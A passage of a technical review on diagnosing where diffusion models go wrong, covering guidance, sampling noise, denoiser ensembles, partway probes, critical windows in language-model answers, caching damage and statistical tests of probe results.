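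The best spacing may also depend on how well the denoiser is trained. *Evaluating the design space of diffusion-based generative models* (Wang, He and Tao, 2024) proves error bounds that cover both training and sampling. Its analysis favours an older spacing for a well-trained denoiser and the one by Karras and colleagues for a less well-trained one. A sweep with a single spacing can therefore mix denoiser error with step error. More steps can also make a metric worse, either because step error was cancelling another error or because of the reference set, as happened with COCO.

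### Guidance strength

FID is usually lowest somewhere in the middle of a guidance sweep, because weak guidance leaves many unrealistic images and strong guidance makes the images too alike. A developer therefore can't tell from the FID value whether to strengthen or weaken guidance.

Chen's signed dispersion reading is meant to show the direction. It compares how similar the real images are to one another with how similar the generated ones are:

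1. Pool the two sets and compute a similarity for every pair of images from their features.
2. Add up the similarities between pairs of real images, and subtract the total for pairs of generated images.
3. Find the mean and standard deviation that this difference would have if someone shuffled the "real" and "generated" labels. Subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation.

For example, suppose three real 1s have slants of −2, 0 and 2, and three generated ones have slants of −1, 0 and 1. Let the similarity of two slants a distance *d* apart be exp(−*d*²/2). The similarities add up to 0.27 for the real pairs and 1.35 for the generated pairs, a difference of −1.08. Over all 20 ways of dividing the six digits into two groups of three, the mean difference is 0 and the standard deviation is 0.89. Dividing −1.08 by 0.89 gives −1.2. A negative value means that the generated digits have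 too little spread, but six digits are far too few to be sure.

Chen repeats this with three similarity measures. One uses the ranks of nearest neighbours, and the others are Gaussian kernels, one wide and one narrow. Each result becomes a tail probability under a normal curve. If *r*₁ ≤ *r*₂ ≤ *r*₃ are the three probabilities, the size of the reading is

*S* = −log min(3*r*₁, 3*r*₂/2, *r*₃).

Chen reports a direction for the reading only if *S* is significant when compared with shuffled labels and all the individually significant measures agree on the direction. In the step sweep, the reading at 5 steps was too little spread, as expected when outputs stay close to the average. At 15 and 25 steps the measures disagreed, so Chen reported no direction.

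Chen then varied the guidance of DiT-XL/2, a large diffusion model trained on ImageNet, using 500 images for each of six categories. These are the results for category 910, wooden spoons:

| Guidance strength | FID | Precision | Recall | Signed reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 121.0 | 0.41 | 0.73 | +44.7 |
| 2 | 76.4 | 0.69 | 0.54 | −5.9 |
| 4 | 92.0 | 0.81 | 0.34 | −71.5 |
| 8 | 121.3 | 0.77 | 0.11 | −128.3 |

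The first and last rows have almost the same FID but opposite symptoms. Precision and recall, read together, also show this, so the signed reading mainly adds a significance test and a single number with a direction. The signed reading measures spread in the encoder's features and cannot show whether extra spread comes from bad images or unusual good ones.

Guidance is off at strength 1, so it can't have caused the excess spread in the first row. The denoiser is probably at fault, and moderate guidance hides the problem but reduces the spread too much. At strength 2 the reading was already negative in all six categories, although FID averaged over the categories was lowest there. SiT-XL/2, a related model, showed nearly the same pattern, with too much spread at strength 1 and too little from 4 upwards.

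Guidance strength may have little to do with a category's worst problem. Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied the same DiT model on category 550, espresso makers, in *Images Speak Louder Than Scores*. They made 50 images at each of nine strengths and rated them with Q-Align, an automatic measure of image quality. The average rating was 2.03 without guidance, peaked at 2.12 at strength 1.3 and fell to 1.54 at strength 5, while real photographs got 2.77. Chen's FID for this category was lowest at strength 2, where the Q-Align rating had already dropped to 1.99.

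So no guidance strength closes most of the gap. Missing data does not fully explain it either, because Shao and colleagues got a rating of 2.46 from the same network. They stored the sampling runs that produced its worst images and steered new runs away from the denoiser's estimates in those runs. Blurry espresso makers were a small part of the training set, and guided sampling had been producing too many of them.

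### Guidance for part of a run

A developer can also switch guidance on for only some noise levels. In *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality*, Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues (2024) first tried this on one-dimensional data with an exact denoiser, so any fault had to come from guidance. At guidance strength 6, the sampler lost nearly all of one of the data's two modes. Turning guidance off at high noise levels brought the mode back, while turning it off at low noise levels changed little.

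They found a similar pattern in large ImageNet models. For the largest, the best FID fell from 1.81 to 1.40 when they applied guidance in only 6 of the 32 steps, all at intermediate noise levels. The gain came mainly from recall, with little change in precision. They had also retuned the guidance strength, from 1.2 to 2.0, so the comparison changes two things at once. When they varied each end of the interval separately, FID rose if guidance extended too far into the high-noise steps.

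A smaller model shows the value of combining two sweeps.

| Steps | FID, guidance throughout | FID, guidance in the middle only |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.49 | 1.84 |
| 32 | 2.23 | 1.68 |
| 64 | 2.27 | 1.70 |

FID stops improving at 32 steps, so step size does not limit this model. Restricting guidance lowers FID by about a quarter at every step count.

In the same experiments, the best interval for guidance depended on the metric. For the largest model, it was a noise level of 0.19 to 1.61 by FID and 0.60 to 5.00 by the distance computed with DINOv2. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues also tried switching guidance on or off at one step at a time, which consistently underestimated the harm. They concluded that the damage builds up over several consecutive steps. Testing a setting at only one step could therefore miss the harm it causes.

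Jin and colleagues later offered a theory of why timing matters when a category consists of several Gaussian modes. Early in the run, guidance pulls samples towards the category's mean multiplied by the guidance strength. If plain 7s make up 80 per cent of the data and sit at +1, and crossed 7s sit at −1, the mean is 0.6, so guidance at strength 4 pulls samples towards 2.4, far to the plain side. In the middle of the run, guidance hardly affects which mode a sample goes to. Samples that start this stage in certain regions still become crossed 7s at any strength, but the early pull has left few samples there. Late in the run, guidance squeezes the samples within each mode together.

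Their tests on large models gave the same result. Strong early guidance reduced overall variety, and strong late guidance reduced fine variation. The late-guidance result is in slight tension with the 2024 finding that guidance at low noise levels is mostly harmless, perhaps because FID is poor at detecting the loss of fine variation.

### Fresh noise during sampling

Some samplers add fresh noise at each step and then remove slightly more than they added. Whether this helps depends on where the errors are. For example, the noisy slants of handwritten 1s should have a variance of 2 at noise level 1. Suppose earlier errors have left the variance at 1.5. The sampler adds noise with a variance of 1, which raises the total to 2.5, and denoises back to level 1. With the correct denoiser, this multiplies the variance by 2/3, giving 1.67. A second round gives 1.78, and further rounds approach 2.

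If a denoiser wrongly assumes that the clean slants have a variance of 1/3, the multiplier becomes 4/7, and the variance approaches 1.33 from any starting point, including the correct one. Fresh noise gradually replaces earlier errors with whatever the denoiser implies at the current noise level.

Karras and colleagues found that fresh noise improved FID for networks that others had trained, but too much of it slowly removed detail from the images with every dataset and network they tested. Exact denoisers did not cause this loss, which suggests that the trained networks were responsible. The researchers suspect that the networks remove slightly too much noise. Making the added noise a little stronger than the theory requires partly restored the detail.

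They then repeated the test after improving the training. On CIFAR-10, any amount of fresh noise now made FID worse. On ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, some fresh noise still helped, but the best amount was much lower. A strong benefit from fresh noise can therefore be a sign of a weak denoiser. The test took some work, because they had to search for the best values of four noise settings for each model.

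*The Effect of Stochasticity in Score-Based Diffusion Sampling* (Schaeffer, Rosa and Valle, 2025) describes the trade-off more precisely. It uses steps small enough to make step error negligible and tracks the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the correct distribution during the run. With an exact denoiser, fresh noise always reduces the divergence. With a trained one, fresh noise helps when the accumulated error is large enough relative to the denoiser's current error. A sampler without fresh noise does better when errors grow quickly near the end, and one with fresh noise does better when errors occur early or in the middle.

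Changing the sampler's settings can show a developer roughly when the denoiser goes wrong, but the answer can depend on the metric. The Kullback–Leibler divergence gives more weight to fidelity when computed in one direction and to coverage when computed in the other. Schaeffer and colleagues give an example in which adding fresh noise improves the divergence in one direction and worsens it in the other.

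When the sampler's settings change, its own arithmetic can also affect the results. *On the Collapse Errors Induced by the Deterministic Sampler for Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that samplers without fresh noise need far fewer steps, so comparing samplers at a low number of steps favours them. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) describes two defects in the most common way of adding noise. The sampler gives the denoiser a slightly wrong noise level, and at some steps it adds too much noise. A bad result might therefore come from the sampler's implementation and not from the denoiser.

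In a toy example with two clusters, *Low-Dimensional Adaptation of Rectified Flow* (2026) also reports fewer samples in the gap when the sampler adds noise, which agrees with the comparison of DDIM and DDPM by Ashiq and colleagues. For diffusion models of text, *On the Error-Correcting Effects of Stochasticity in Discrete Diffusion* (2026) found that a previously reported benefit of randomness disappeared without nucleus sampling, which restricts the model to its most probable words. The benefit needed both settings, so varying only the randomness would have wrongly attributed it to randomness alone.

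### Better and worse denoisers

None of these tests changes the denoiser. A more direct test is to improve its estimates and see whether the images improve. In *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?*, Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this by training several copies of a network from different random starting points and averaging their estimates at each sampling step. Averaging reduces squared error when the copies make different mistakes. If two copies are off by +0.3 and −0.1, their squared errors average 0.05, but their mean is off by 0.1, which gives a squared error of 0.01.

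The table gives their CIFAR-10 results, with FID computed from 10,000 images. The loss is the average error on noisy images, weighted by noise level. The last two rows are for networks trained without two of the ten categories, a different pair for each network.

| Denoiser | Loss | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Single network (average of five) | 0.0284 | 4.79 |
| Mean of the five | 0.0280 | 4.98 |
| Single network missing two categories (average of five) | 0.0289 | 9.65 |
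| Mean of those five | 0.0284 | 7.13 |

Averaging lowered the loss in both cases but made FID slightly worse in the first. The first and last rows have the same loss but very different FIDs. The differences in loss are only about as large as the variation between repeated measurements, but the paper proves that averaging such copies reduces the expected loss.

On portraits, averaging four networks gave an FID of 23.44, compared with 24.20 for a typical single network and 21.7 for the best one. Choosing one of the four at random for each image gave the best FID, 20.36, even though this doesn't lower the loss.

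The first two rows don't rule out the denoiser as the cause of the failure, because averaging removes only the errors that differ between copies. The copies may share errors, since Razafindralambo and colleagues cite evidence that separately trained diffusion models end up with similar estimates. Averaging did improve FID when the copies had trained only briefly, but with more training the gain shrank, and eventually averaging made FID worse.

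They also made a denoiser worse on purpose. At every sampling step, they added a random vector to its output, with a length equal to a fixed fraction of the output's length. They tried many fractions, and as the fraction grew, FID varied in a way they call "significant and chaotic". They estimated the uncertainty of each FID value by resampling the images 100 times, which makes it less likely that the variations were only sampling noise.

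If a small disturbance of the denoiser can move FID up or down unpredictably, a change in FID after a single change of setting may be due to chance. Testing several values of the setting, and repeating the tests with different starting noise, gives better evidence, especially if the metric follows the curve expected from the suspected fault.

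## What does interfering partway through a sampling run show?

Changing the number of steps or the guidance strength usually alters the whole run, so a better FID doesn't show which steps were responsible. Researchers can narrow this down by interfering at one chosen moment and leaving the rest of the run alone. They can switch to a different denoiser, restart the run with fresh noise, or add a faint pattern to the image and track it to the end.

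### Replacing the denoiser for part of a run

Bertrand and colleagues used replacement to study when a model's images stop being copies. A denoiser that exactly minimises its training error can only reproduce training images. This "training-set denoiser" needs no training, because its estimate is the average of all training images, each weighted by how likely it is to have produced the current noisy image.

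Suppose the training set contains two handwritten 1s, with slants of −1 and +1, and the current noisy slant is 0.5. At a noise level of 2, the nearer example gets 56 per cent of the weight and the estimate is 0.12. At a noise level of 0.5, the nearer example gets 98 per cent and the estimate is 0.96. In an image with thousands of pixels, one example gets nearly all the weight much sooner, because the differences add up over the pixels. On CIFAR-10 this happened before the run was a fifth of the way from noise to image.

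The experiment joins the two denoisers together:

1. Train an ordinary flow matching network.
2. Draw 256 images of pure noise and reuse them throughout.
3. Follow the training-set denoiser from the start of the run (time 0) to a time *τ*, then the trained network from *τ* to the finished image (time 1).
4. Measure how far each output is from its nearest training image, using the features of an image-recognition network, and average the distances.

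When *τ* is 0, the network does all the denoising and the images are new, whereas at 1 they are exact copies of training images. On both CIFAR-10 and a set of celebrity portraits, outputs for *τ* up to 0.2 were as far from the training images as those the network made alone. Above 0.2 the distance fell, and from 0.4 onwards each output was almost the same as the copy that the training-set denoiser made from the same noise.

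The network's estimates differ most from the training-set denoiser's around time 0.15 and close to time 1. The late errors can't be the source of new images, because runs that switch to the network at 0.4 include all of them and still produce near-copies of training images. Bertrand and colleagues conclude that generalisation arises early in the run.

Handing over to the network at 0.2 skips the peak in its errors at 0.15, yet the images are still new. The network's behavior after 0.2 is therefore enough to avoid copying, and its behavior between 0.2 and 0.4 is essential in these hybrid runs. Its errors before 0.2 may also help in an ordinary run, but this experiment can't show that. Swapping the order wouldn't show it either, because a run that finishes with the training-set denoiser always ends on a training image.

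Knowing when the network departs from copying doesn't explain why. A network too small to fit the training-set denoiser and a large network whose training stopped early could both give this result. Bertrand and colleagues say they have not worked out what the network learns instead, particularly away from the paths that the training-set denoiser would take. Distance from the training set also doesn't guarantee quality, since a smear is far from every training image too.

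### Starting from a noised real image

An evaluator can also replace the early part of a run by adding noise to a real image and letting the model remove it. In *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024) did this with a diffusion model of ImageNet photographs that takes 1,000 steps and receives no category as input.

Adding a little noise changed only fine details, such as a leopard's eyes. Near the halfway point, the category of the restored image changed abruptly. Past that point, the model produced a different kind of object but often reused small parts of the original. For example, a dog became a jaguar with the dog's paws and ears, and a car became a sofa whose armrests kept the shape of the headlights.

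To measure this, they passed 10,000 originals and their restored versions through an image-recognition network and compared the two at every layer. Similarity in the early layers, which respond to edges and textures, declined smoothly as the noise increased. Similarity in the final layer, which determines the category, dropped sharply around the midpoint. Beyond that point, the originals and restored versions were most alike in the early layers. Earlier experiments with portraits had suggested that only large-scale features survive heavy noise.

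Sclocchi and colleagues reproduce this pattern in a mathematical model where a category generates parts and each part generates smaller parts. As the number of levels grows, the chance of recovering the category collapses at one noise level, while the chance of recovering small parts declines gradually. In a follow-up, *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models*, Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues (2024) found that changes to images and text come in connected chunks, which are largest near that noise level. This might let a developer find this noise level without a classifier.

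The design can also help locate a fault. If a perfect model denoises many noised real images, its outputs follow the real distribution, whatever the noise level. A developer can compute an output metric at several noise levels and look for the level at which the metric starts to worsen. Any error must come from the steps after the restart, because the starting images were correct.

Three of the models of handwritten 1s with an output variance of 0.5 show how this works: the one that takes a single step, the one with the wrong denoiser, and the one whose starting noise varies too little. These are the output variances when each model restores noised real slants, which have a variance of 1:

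| Start of the run | Single step | Wrong denoiser | Wrong starting noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real slants, noise level 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Real slants, noise level 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Real slants, noise level 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| The model's own starting noise | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The last column shows that the starting noise is at fault, which the finished outputs of an ordinary run could not show. The other two columns are similar, but increasing the number of steps would distinguish them.

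### Restarting a run with fresh noise

*Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models* (Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2024) restarts sampling from the model's own run. It copies a run at a chosen noise level, finishes both copies with independent noise, and records whether they end in the same class. Repeating this over many runs gives the probability that copies made at that noise level end in the same class. The method requires a sampler that adds noise at each step, since otherwise the two copies would be identical.

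Suppose the model makes horses and cars equally often. If a run has a chance *p* of ending as a horse, its two copies agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². This is 0.5 when the outcome is still open and 1 when it is fixed. Biroli and colleagues place the transition, which they call speciation, where the copies agree with probability 0.775. If the outcome were equally settled in every run, each would have an 87 per cent chance of ending in its likelier class.

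They also predict the noise level at which it occurs. When the data consist of two very different classes, the images vary most in roughly the direction that separates the classes. Noise hides the class once the variance of the noise is about as large as the variance of the data in that direction. For horses and cars from CIFAR-10, this variance was 16.7, which gives a noise level of about 4.1 in the units of the pixel values. For larger images of churches and conference rooms, it was 60.5, which gives about 7.8.

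Biroli and colleagues trained diffusion models on five image datasets, each with two classes, and used a classifier to label the outputs. Agreement was about 0.5 well above the predicted noise level and approached 1 well below it. After they rescaled each curve by its predicted time, the five curves nearly coincided. The prediction requires only the training images, so it is an easy way to decide which noise levels to examine.

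When a model makes too few 7s, the transition suggests examining the denoiser at and above the noise levels where digits separate. Biroli and colleagues likewise expect that a denoiser smoother than the exact one could produce realistic images in the wrong proportions, because its errors would matter before speciation. But agreement between copies doesn't show whether the proportions are wrong, because a perfect model also goes through speciation and a biased one can have copies that agree just as often. The evaluator has to record which classes the copies end in, as well as whether they match.

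The threshold also assumes balanced classes. If a model makes horses 90 per cent of the time, two independent images agree with probability 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, so the curve is above 0.775 from the start of sampling. The threshold is also partly a convention. *Dynamical Regimes of Multimodal Diffusion Models* (2026) runs a similar test on models with two linked outputs and uses 0.55, which corresponds to only a 66 per cent chance of the more likely class. Speciation times from different studies are therefore not directly comparable.

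#### When a run settles on a training image

The same procedure can show when copying a training image becomes inevitable, by counting how often the two copies end on the same training image instead of in the same class. Biroli and colleagues did this with models trained on 200 or 2,000 images, few enough for the networks to copy. As a check, they recorded the last time the nearest training image changed during each run. On average, this last change came at the point where about 60 per cent of the copied pairs ended on the same image, so the two methods broadly agree.

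They call this transition collapse, and for Gaussian clusters they calculate when it occurs under the training-set denoiser. In terms of noise level, the result is

*t* = *s* / √(*n*^(2/*d*) − 1),

where *s* is the spread of each cluster, *n* the number of training examples and *d* the number of dimensions. The formula comes from comparing volumes. Noise surrounds each training example with a ball, and while the balls are too small to fill the region that real noisy data occupy, a run inside one ball is heading for its centre.

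With 3,072 dimensions, as in a small colour image, collapse occurs at a noise level of 14.2 times *s* for 2,000 examples and 11.9 times *s* for 50,000, so having 25 times as much data hardly delays it. Bringing the level down to *s* would take 2¹⁵³⁶ examples. Real images vary in far fewer independent ways than this model assumes, so these numbers don't apply to them directly. But they do explain why the training-set denoiser in Bertrand and colleagues' experiment fixes the final image so early, and why a trained network has to depart from that denoiser early to produce something new.

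*Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) extends both transitions from continuous pixel values to discrete symbols. It tests speciation on black-and-white MNIST digits and collapse on a dataset of film descriptions.

### Resampling text from a chosen word

Most language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so an evaluator can easily cut off an answer partway and have the model continue from there many times. *Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) treats this as the same operation as noising and restoring an image, since both remove information and have the model fill it in again.

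Earlier work, including *Critical windows* (2024), studied the short intervals in which a diffusion model fixes some feature of its output. Li, Karan and Chen prove a result about these windows for both diffusion and autoregressive models. For example, suppose a model has written a story about a cat. If it loses a little of the story and rewrites that part, the story will still be about a cat. If it loses most of the story, the rewrite could be any story the model might have written from scratch. The critical window lies between these two amounts of removal.

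They checked this on a case where the right result was known. They had Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, fill in five blanks, choosing between two words for each, such as "Pirate" or "Ninja". They then cut the answer off at different points and resampled the rest, using 10,000 generations. The probability of getting the same answers back jumped exactly at the first characters that identified each choice.

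Their larger experiment used three small open models and seven sets of mathematics and reasoning questions. For 400 questions per set, they cut each answer at a series of points and resampled 100 times from each point. They counted a critical window wherever the probability of reaching the original final answer rose by more than 0.5 between neighbouring points. On MATH, a set of competition problems, windows occurred in 42.2 per cent of answers from Llama 3.1, 30.2 per cent from Phi-3 and 16.6 per cent from Qwen 2.5. Answers with windows were less accurate on every set. The largest gap was 73 percentage points, for Llama on one set of easy science questions.

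The definition of a window would produce much of this pattern even if sudden turns didn't cause mistakes. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 80 per cent of the time. The probability of repeating a correct answer starts at 0.8, so it can't jump by more than 0.5 unless it first falls. For a wrong answer, the probability starts at 0.2 at most and has to reach 1, which leaves room for such a jump. Windows will therefore be more common among wrong answers whenever the model is usually right. The position of the jump is more informative, because it shows which part of the reasoning determined the answer.

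Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, also change the word itself. They had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, write one answer. At each token position in that answer, they took up to ten alternatives with at least a 5 per cent chance of being chosen, and generated 30 continuations from each. A second language model extracted the final answers. They then weighted these by the probabilities of the texts to estimate how likely each outcome was at every point.

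One question asked GPT-3.5 about an American actress born on 19 June 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the 34th token, when the model wrote "Mia" and went on to name Mia Sara, who was born on 19 June 1967. After "Mia", almost every continuation gave the wrong answer. Continuations that began with "Robin" instead had a completely different distribution of outcomes. The preceding text was the same, so the difference comes from that one word and what the model wrote after it.

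Bigelow and colleagues found at least one abrupt change in 63 per cent of answers to a letter puzzle, 43 per cent on a general-knowledge test, 27 per cent on school maths problems and none on a coin-flipping puzzle. Some changes occurred at tokens that seem irrelevant, such as an opening bracket. These percentages are weak evidence about current systems because they come from about 30 questions per task and a model that is now far out of date. The method also requires a lot of computation, about a million tokens for each answer analysed.

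### Small pushes of equal strength

Restarting changes everything random in the rest of a run. A push is a smaller change in which the evaluator adds a faint pattern to the image during a few steps and keeps the starting noise and all later noise the same. The evaluator then measures how the finished image changes.

The steps after a push change how much it affects the output. For handwritten 1s with the correct denoiser and very small steps, these later steps divide a push made at noise level *t* by √(1 + *t*²). Shifting the slant by 1 at noise level 3 moves the final slant by 0.32, while the same shift at level 1 moves it by 0.71. A shift of +1 at level 3 followed by −0.45 at level 1 leaves the output unchanged. But when the data form separate clusters, a small early push can change the output greatly by sending the run to another cluster.

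Guo and colleagues tested this on four image models trained on ImageNet. ADM and two sizes of JiT work on pixels, while DiT works on compressed images. They divided the 128 sampling steps into eight windows of 16 and applied a push in one window at a time. The pushes were patterns ranging from uniform brightness to fine stripes, and every push on a given model changed the distribution of complete runs by the same amount. To measure the response, they made one run with the push and one with its opposite, then divided the difference between the outputs by twice the push's strength.

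The table gives the average response in the pushed pattern itself. The stripes have eight light and dark cycles across the image.

| Window pushed | JiT-B, brightness | JiT-B, stripes | ADM, brightness | ADM, stripes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (noisiest) | 3.31 | 0.38 | 70.7 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 35.1 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 13.8 | 1.04 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 5.74 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 2.71 | 0.91 |
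| 8 (cleanest) | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

For ADM, the most sensitive window is the first for overall brightness and the fourth for stripes. For DiT, it is the third for brightness and the fifth for the finest pattern tested. This fits the restart experiments, in which broad content became fixed before detail. In JiT-B, however, even stripes respond most in the first window, although their response fades more slowly than that of brightness. A developer therefore can't assume that two models are most sensitive at the same stage.

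Pushes of equal strength have the same path cost, but their sizes in pixels can differ. A shift of a given size has a lower path cost where the sampler adds more fresh noise, so the pushes there can be larger. With the noise settings used for JiT, each step's push is about ten times larger in the first window than in the last. The brightness response is 177 times larger, so the later steps account for the remaining factor of about 18.

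The choice of scale also affects which pattern seems most vulnerable. In JiT-B's first window, the brightness response is almost nine times the stripe response. But brightness varies much more than stripes do between ordinary images, and relative to each pattern's variation, the stripe response is nearly four times the brightness response.

For very small pushes, Guo and colleagues can calculate the response without a second run by using the derivative of each remaining step to carry the push forward. On 32 DiT runs, the calculation gave the same most sensitive window as real pushes for all three patterns they compared, but it overestimated the size of the response. The measured peaks were 37, 48 and 88 per cent of the calculated ones, from the coarsest pattern to the finest.

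### Finding where caching damages images

Caching speeds up a sampler by reusing an earlier network output instead of computing a new one. It is a good test for the method because the fault is known and its size at each step can be measured. Guo and colleagues divided 64 steps into eight windows. In one window at a time, they computed the network's output at the first step and reused it for the other seven. They then measured the mean squared difference between the resulting image and the one made from the same noise without caching.

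They tried three ways of predicting which windows would cause the largest differences. The simplest added up the squared size of the errors that caching introduces at each step. Another added up the path cost of these errors. Their own method carries each error through the remaining steps and adds the results, so that errors can grow, shrink or cancel. The table gives the rank correlation between each prediction and the measured damage over the eight windows, averaged over 64 images per model.

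| Model | Errors carried to the output | Size of errors | Path cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| JiT-B | 0.95 | 0.21 | −0.48 |
| JiT-L | 0.98 | 0.24 | −0.43 |
| ADM | 0.98 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| DiT | 0.98 | 0.50 | −0.31 |

With eight windows and no ties, a correlation of 0.98 means that the predicted order had only one neighbouring pair swapped. The two simpler measures did poorly. For ADM, both ranked the windows in nearly the reverse order, so a developer using them to decide where caching was safe would have chosen some of the most harmful windows. Path cost probably does badly because it divides by the noise variance, which makes errors near the end of a run look serious even though few steps remain to amplify them.

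The method ranks the windows by damage much better than it predicts the amount of damage, and those predictions were sometimes substantially wrong. It also needs the uncached run and the derivatives of every later step, so it is useful for studying caching in advance but would save no time while generating images. "Damage" means only that the image differs from the uncached one, so an image that changed from one good photograph of a dog to another would count as badly damaged.

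Applying this to an ordinary failure is harder. With caching, the correct output at each step is what the network would have computed without the cache, so Guo and colleagues could measure the error and then follow its effects. If the network is at fault, nobody has the correct output to compare it with. The training-set denoiser can't serve as the reference, because a model that matched it perfectly would only copy training examples. Without a reference, a developer can still use pushes to find the steps where an error would matter most, but can't use them to show that the network makes an error there.

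## When does a probe justify naming a cause?

A probe can show that changing one thing in the sampling process changes the outputs. Naming a particular fault as the cause of the failure in normal use takes more evidence. The candidate faults must predict different responses to the probe, and the observed response must be larger than chance variation. The runs with and without the change should use the same random inputs. The probe should also have detected the same kind of fault in a model where someone deliberately introduced it.

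### Faults that predict different responses

Developers sometimes edit a text-to-image model so that it no longer draws a concept such as dogs or Van Gogh's style. If the prompt "dog" stops producing dogs, the model may have lost the ability to draw them, or the edit may only steer it away when the prompt asks for one. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) tested seven editing methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with probes that could distinguish these two cases. In one probe, the unedited model ran the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps and the edited model finished the image. The edited model should finish the dog if it can still draw dogs, and otherwise produce something else.

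The table gives the share of images in which a classifier recognised the concept, for three of the methods.

| Probe | UCE | STEREO | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 4.4% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Input optimised to bring the concept back | 71.2% | 6.3% | 0.6% |
| Unedited model runs the first 5 steps | 42.7% | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Unedited model runs the first 10 steps | 62.1% | 21.2% | 3.2% |

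The methods differ little on the ordinary prompt, but the probes show that UCE mostly avoids the concept. STEREO is harder to judge because the unfinished image may already contain most of a dog after 10 steps, so the edited model may only be filling in detail. Gradient ascent resisted every probe in the table, but it may have damaged the model's ability to generate images in general. The classifier recognised only 52 per cent of its images of unrelated concepts, compared with 75 per cent for UCE.

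### Chance variation and shared random inputs

In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained the same SiT image model 25 times with different random seeds and generated ten sets of images from each network. FID averaged 34.74, with a standard deviation of 0.14 between sets from the same network and 0.44 between networks.

Most probes don't change the network, so only the smaller standard deviation, 0.14, applies to them. The difference in FID between two independent sample sets then has a standard deviation of 0.14 × √2, or about 0.2, and a change of less than about 0.4 is little evidence of an effect. If a probe involves retraining, for example on extra data, the threshold rises to about 1.2, or 3.6 per cent of the FID. These figures come from one model family and one dataset, so evaluators should measure the variation in their own case.

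Using the same starting noise and prompts in both arms can reduce this variation. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, gives the formula. If each arm has standard deviation *σ* and the two arms have correlation *ρ*, the mean difference over *n* pairs has variance

2*σ*²(1 − *ρ*)/*n*.

With *ρ* = 0.9, ten pairs are as precise as 100 independent runs in each arm. If *ρ* is negative, pairing makes the comparison less precise. Sharma tested pairing in a simulated economy, where adding a basic income lowered a measure of wealth inequality by 0.039. With 22 shared seeds, the 95 per cent interval for the change ran from −0.052 to −0.027. Treating the same runs as independent widened the interval to −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero.

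*Shiva-DiT* (2026) applies pairing to images by comparing a more efficient version of a diffusion model with the full one on the same prompts and the same five seeds. The efficient version had the lower FID in every comparison, by 0.74 to 1.36, while the standard deviation of FID between seeds was at most 0.27.

Sharing the noise also makes individual runs comparable. In a one-dimensional example, *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (2025) used one network and the same starting noises at several guidance strengths, so guidance alone explains the differences between the paths. Jin and colleagues ran several copies of an image from the same noise to an intermediate step, added a small amount of different noise to each, and finished them with either weak or strong guidance. The mean squared difference between the finished images was 0.0103 with weak guidance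 and 0.0025 with strong guidance. This shows that strong late guidance removed fine variation for the single prompt tested.

### Testing the probe on a planted fault

A probe that detects a fault in a failing model might give the same result for a healthy one. A developer can check this by planting a fault in a working model and running the probe on both that model and an unaltered copy.

*Well-Typed ComfyUI Cannot Go Wrong* (2026) starts with working image-generation workflows, which chain together several model files, and changes one thing in each, such as swapping a file for an incompatible one. The researchers predicted from the documentation which changes would be faults, then ran all 1,837 workflows because the documentation could be wrong. Some faults give a wrong image without any error message. *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (2026) checks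 both that the planted change took effect and that the faulty run behaves differently from a clean run with the same seeds.

Planting a fault can also leave traces that reveal it. *CatchBench* (2026) planted faults in 188 recorded runs of AI coding agents. A simple check for these traces alone located all 188 faults and flagged none of the clean runs. A detection method could therefore get a perfect result on this test without recognising the faults themselves.

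A researcher can deliberately give a diffusion model excessive guidance by changing one setting, but creating a data gap requires training, as when Razafindralambo and colleagues trained networks without two of the ten CIFAR-10 categories.

### Errors made by the probe itself

Inversion is a probe that works backwards from an image to the starting noise that would produce it. Image editors use it to regenerate a picture with a changed prompt, but it often fails under strong guidance. The common method, DDIM inversion, approximates each step, so a failed reconstruction may come from the approximation. Zeng, Hosoya and colleagues (2026) wanted to study the failure itself in *When Does High-CFG Diffusion Inversion Fail?*, so they used fixed-point inversion, which guesses the earlier, noisier image, uses the guess to compute a better one, and repeats. They generated the images themselves, so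 they knew the true starting noise. They also skipped decoding and re-encoding, which would have added the autoencoder's errors.

One experiment tested 700 prompts with the same ten starting noises each. Some prompts worked with nearly every noise, some failed with nearly every noise, and others depended on the noise. The total push that guidance gave the run had a correlation of −0.69 with a prompt's average reconstruction quality, but only −0.09 within a group of ten noise-dependent prompts. For "a plant against a wall", two noises had total pushes of 22.26 and 22.14, but one reconstruction was almost exact and the other failed.

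Fixed-point inversion can fail even when a correct value exists. Suppose that value solves *z* = 3 − 2*z*, so *z* is 1. Starting from a guess of 1.1, the method computes 0.8, then 1.4, then 0.2, moving further from 1 each time. Moving only a third of the way towards each new value reaches exactly 1 on the first move. Zeng and colleagues later used smaller moves like this, and also lowered the guidance at steps that still failed. Their reconstructions were better than those from a strong existing method, but because they made both changes, the result doesn't show how many of the original failures came from the solver.

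### Predicting a failure and repairing it

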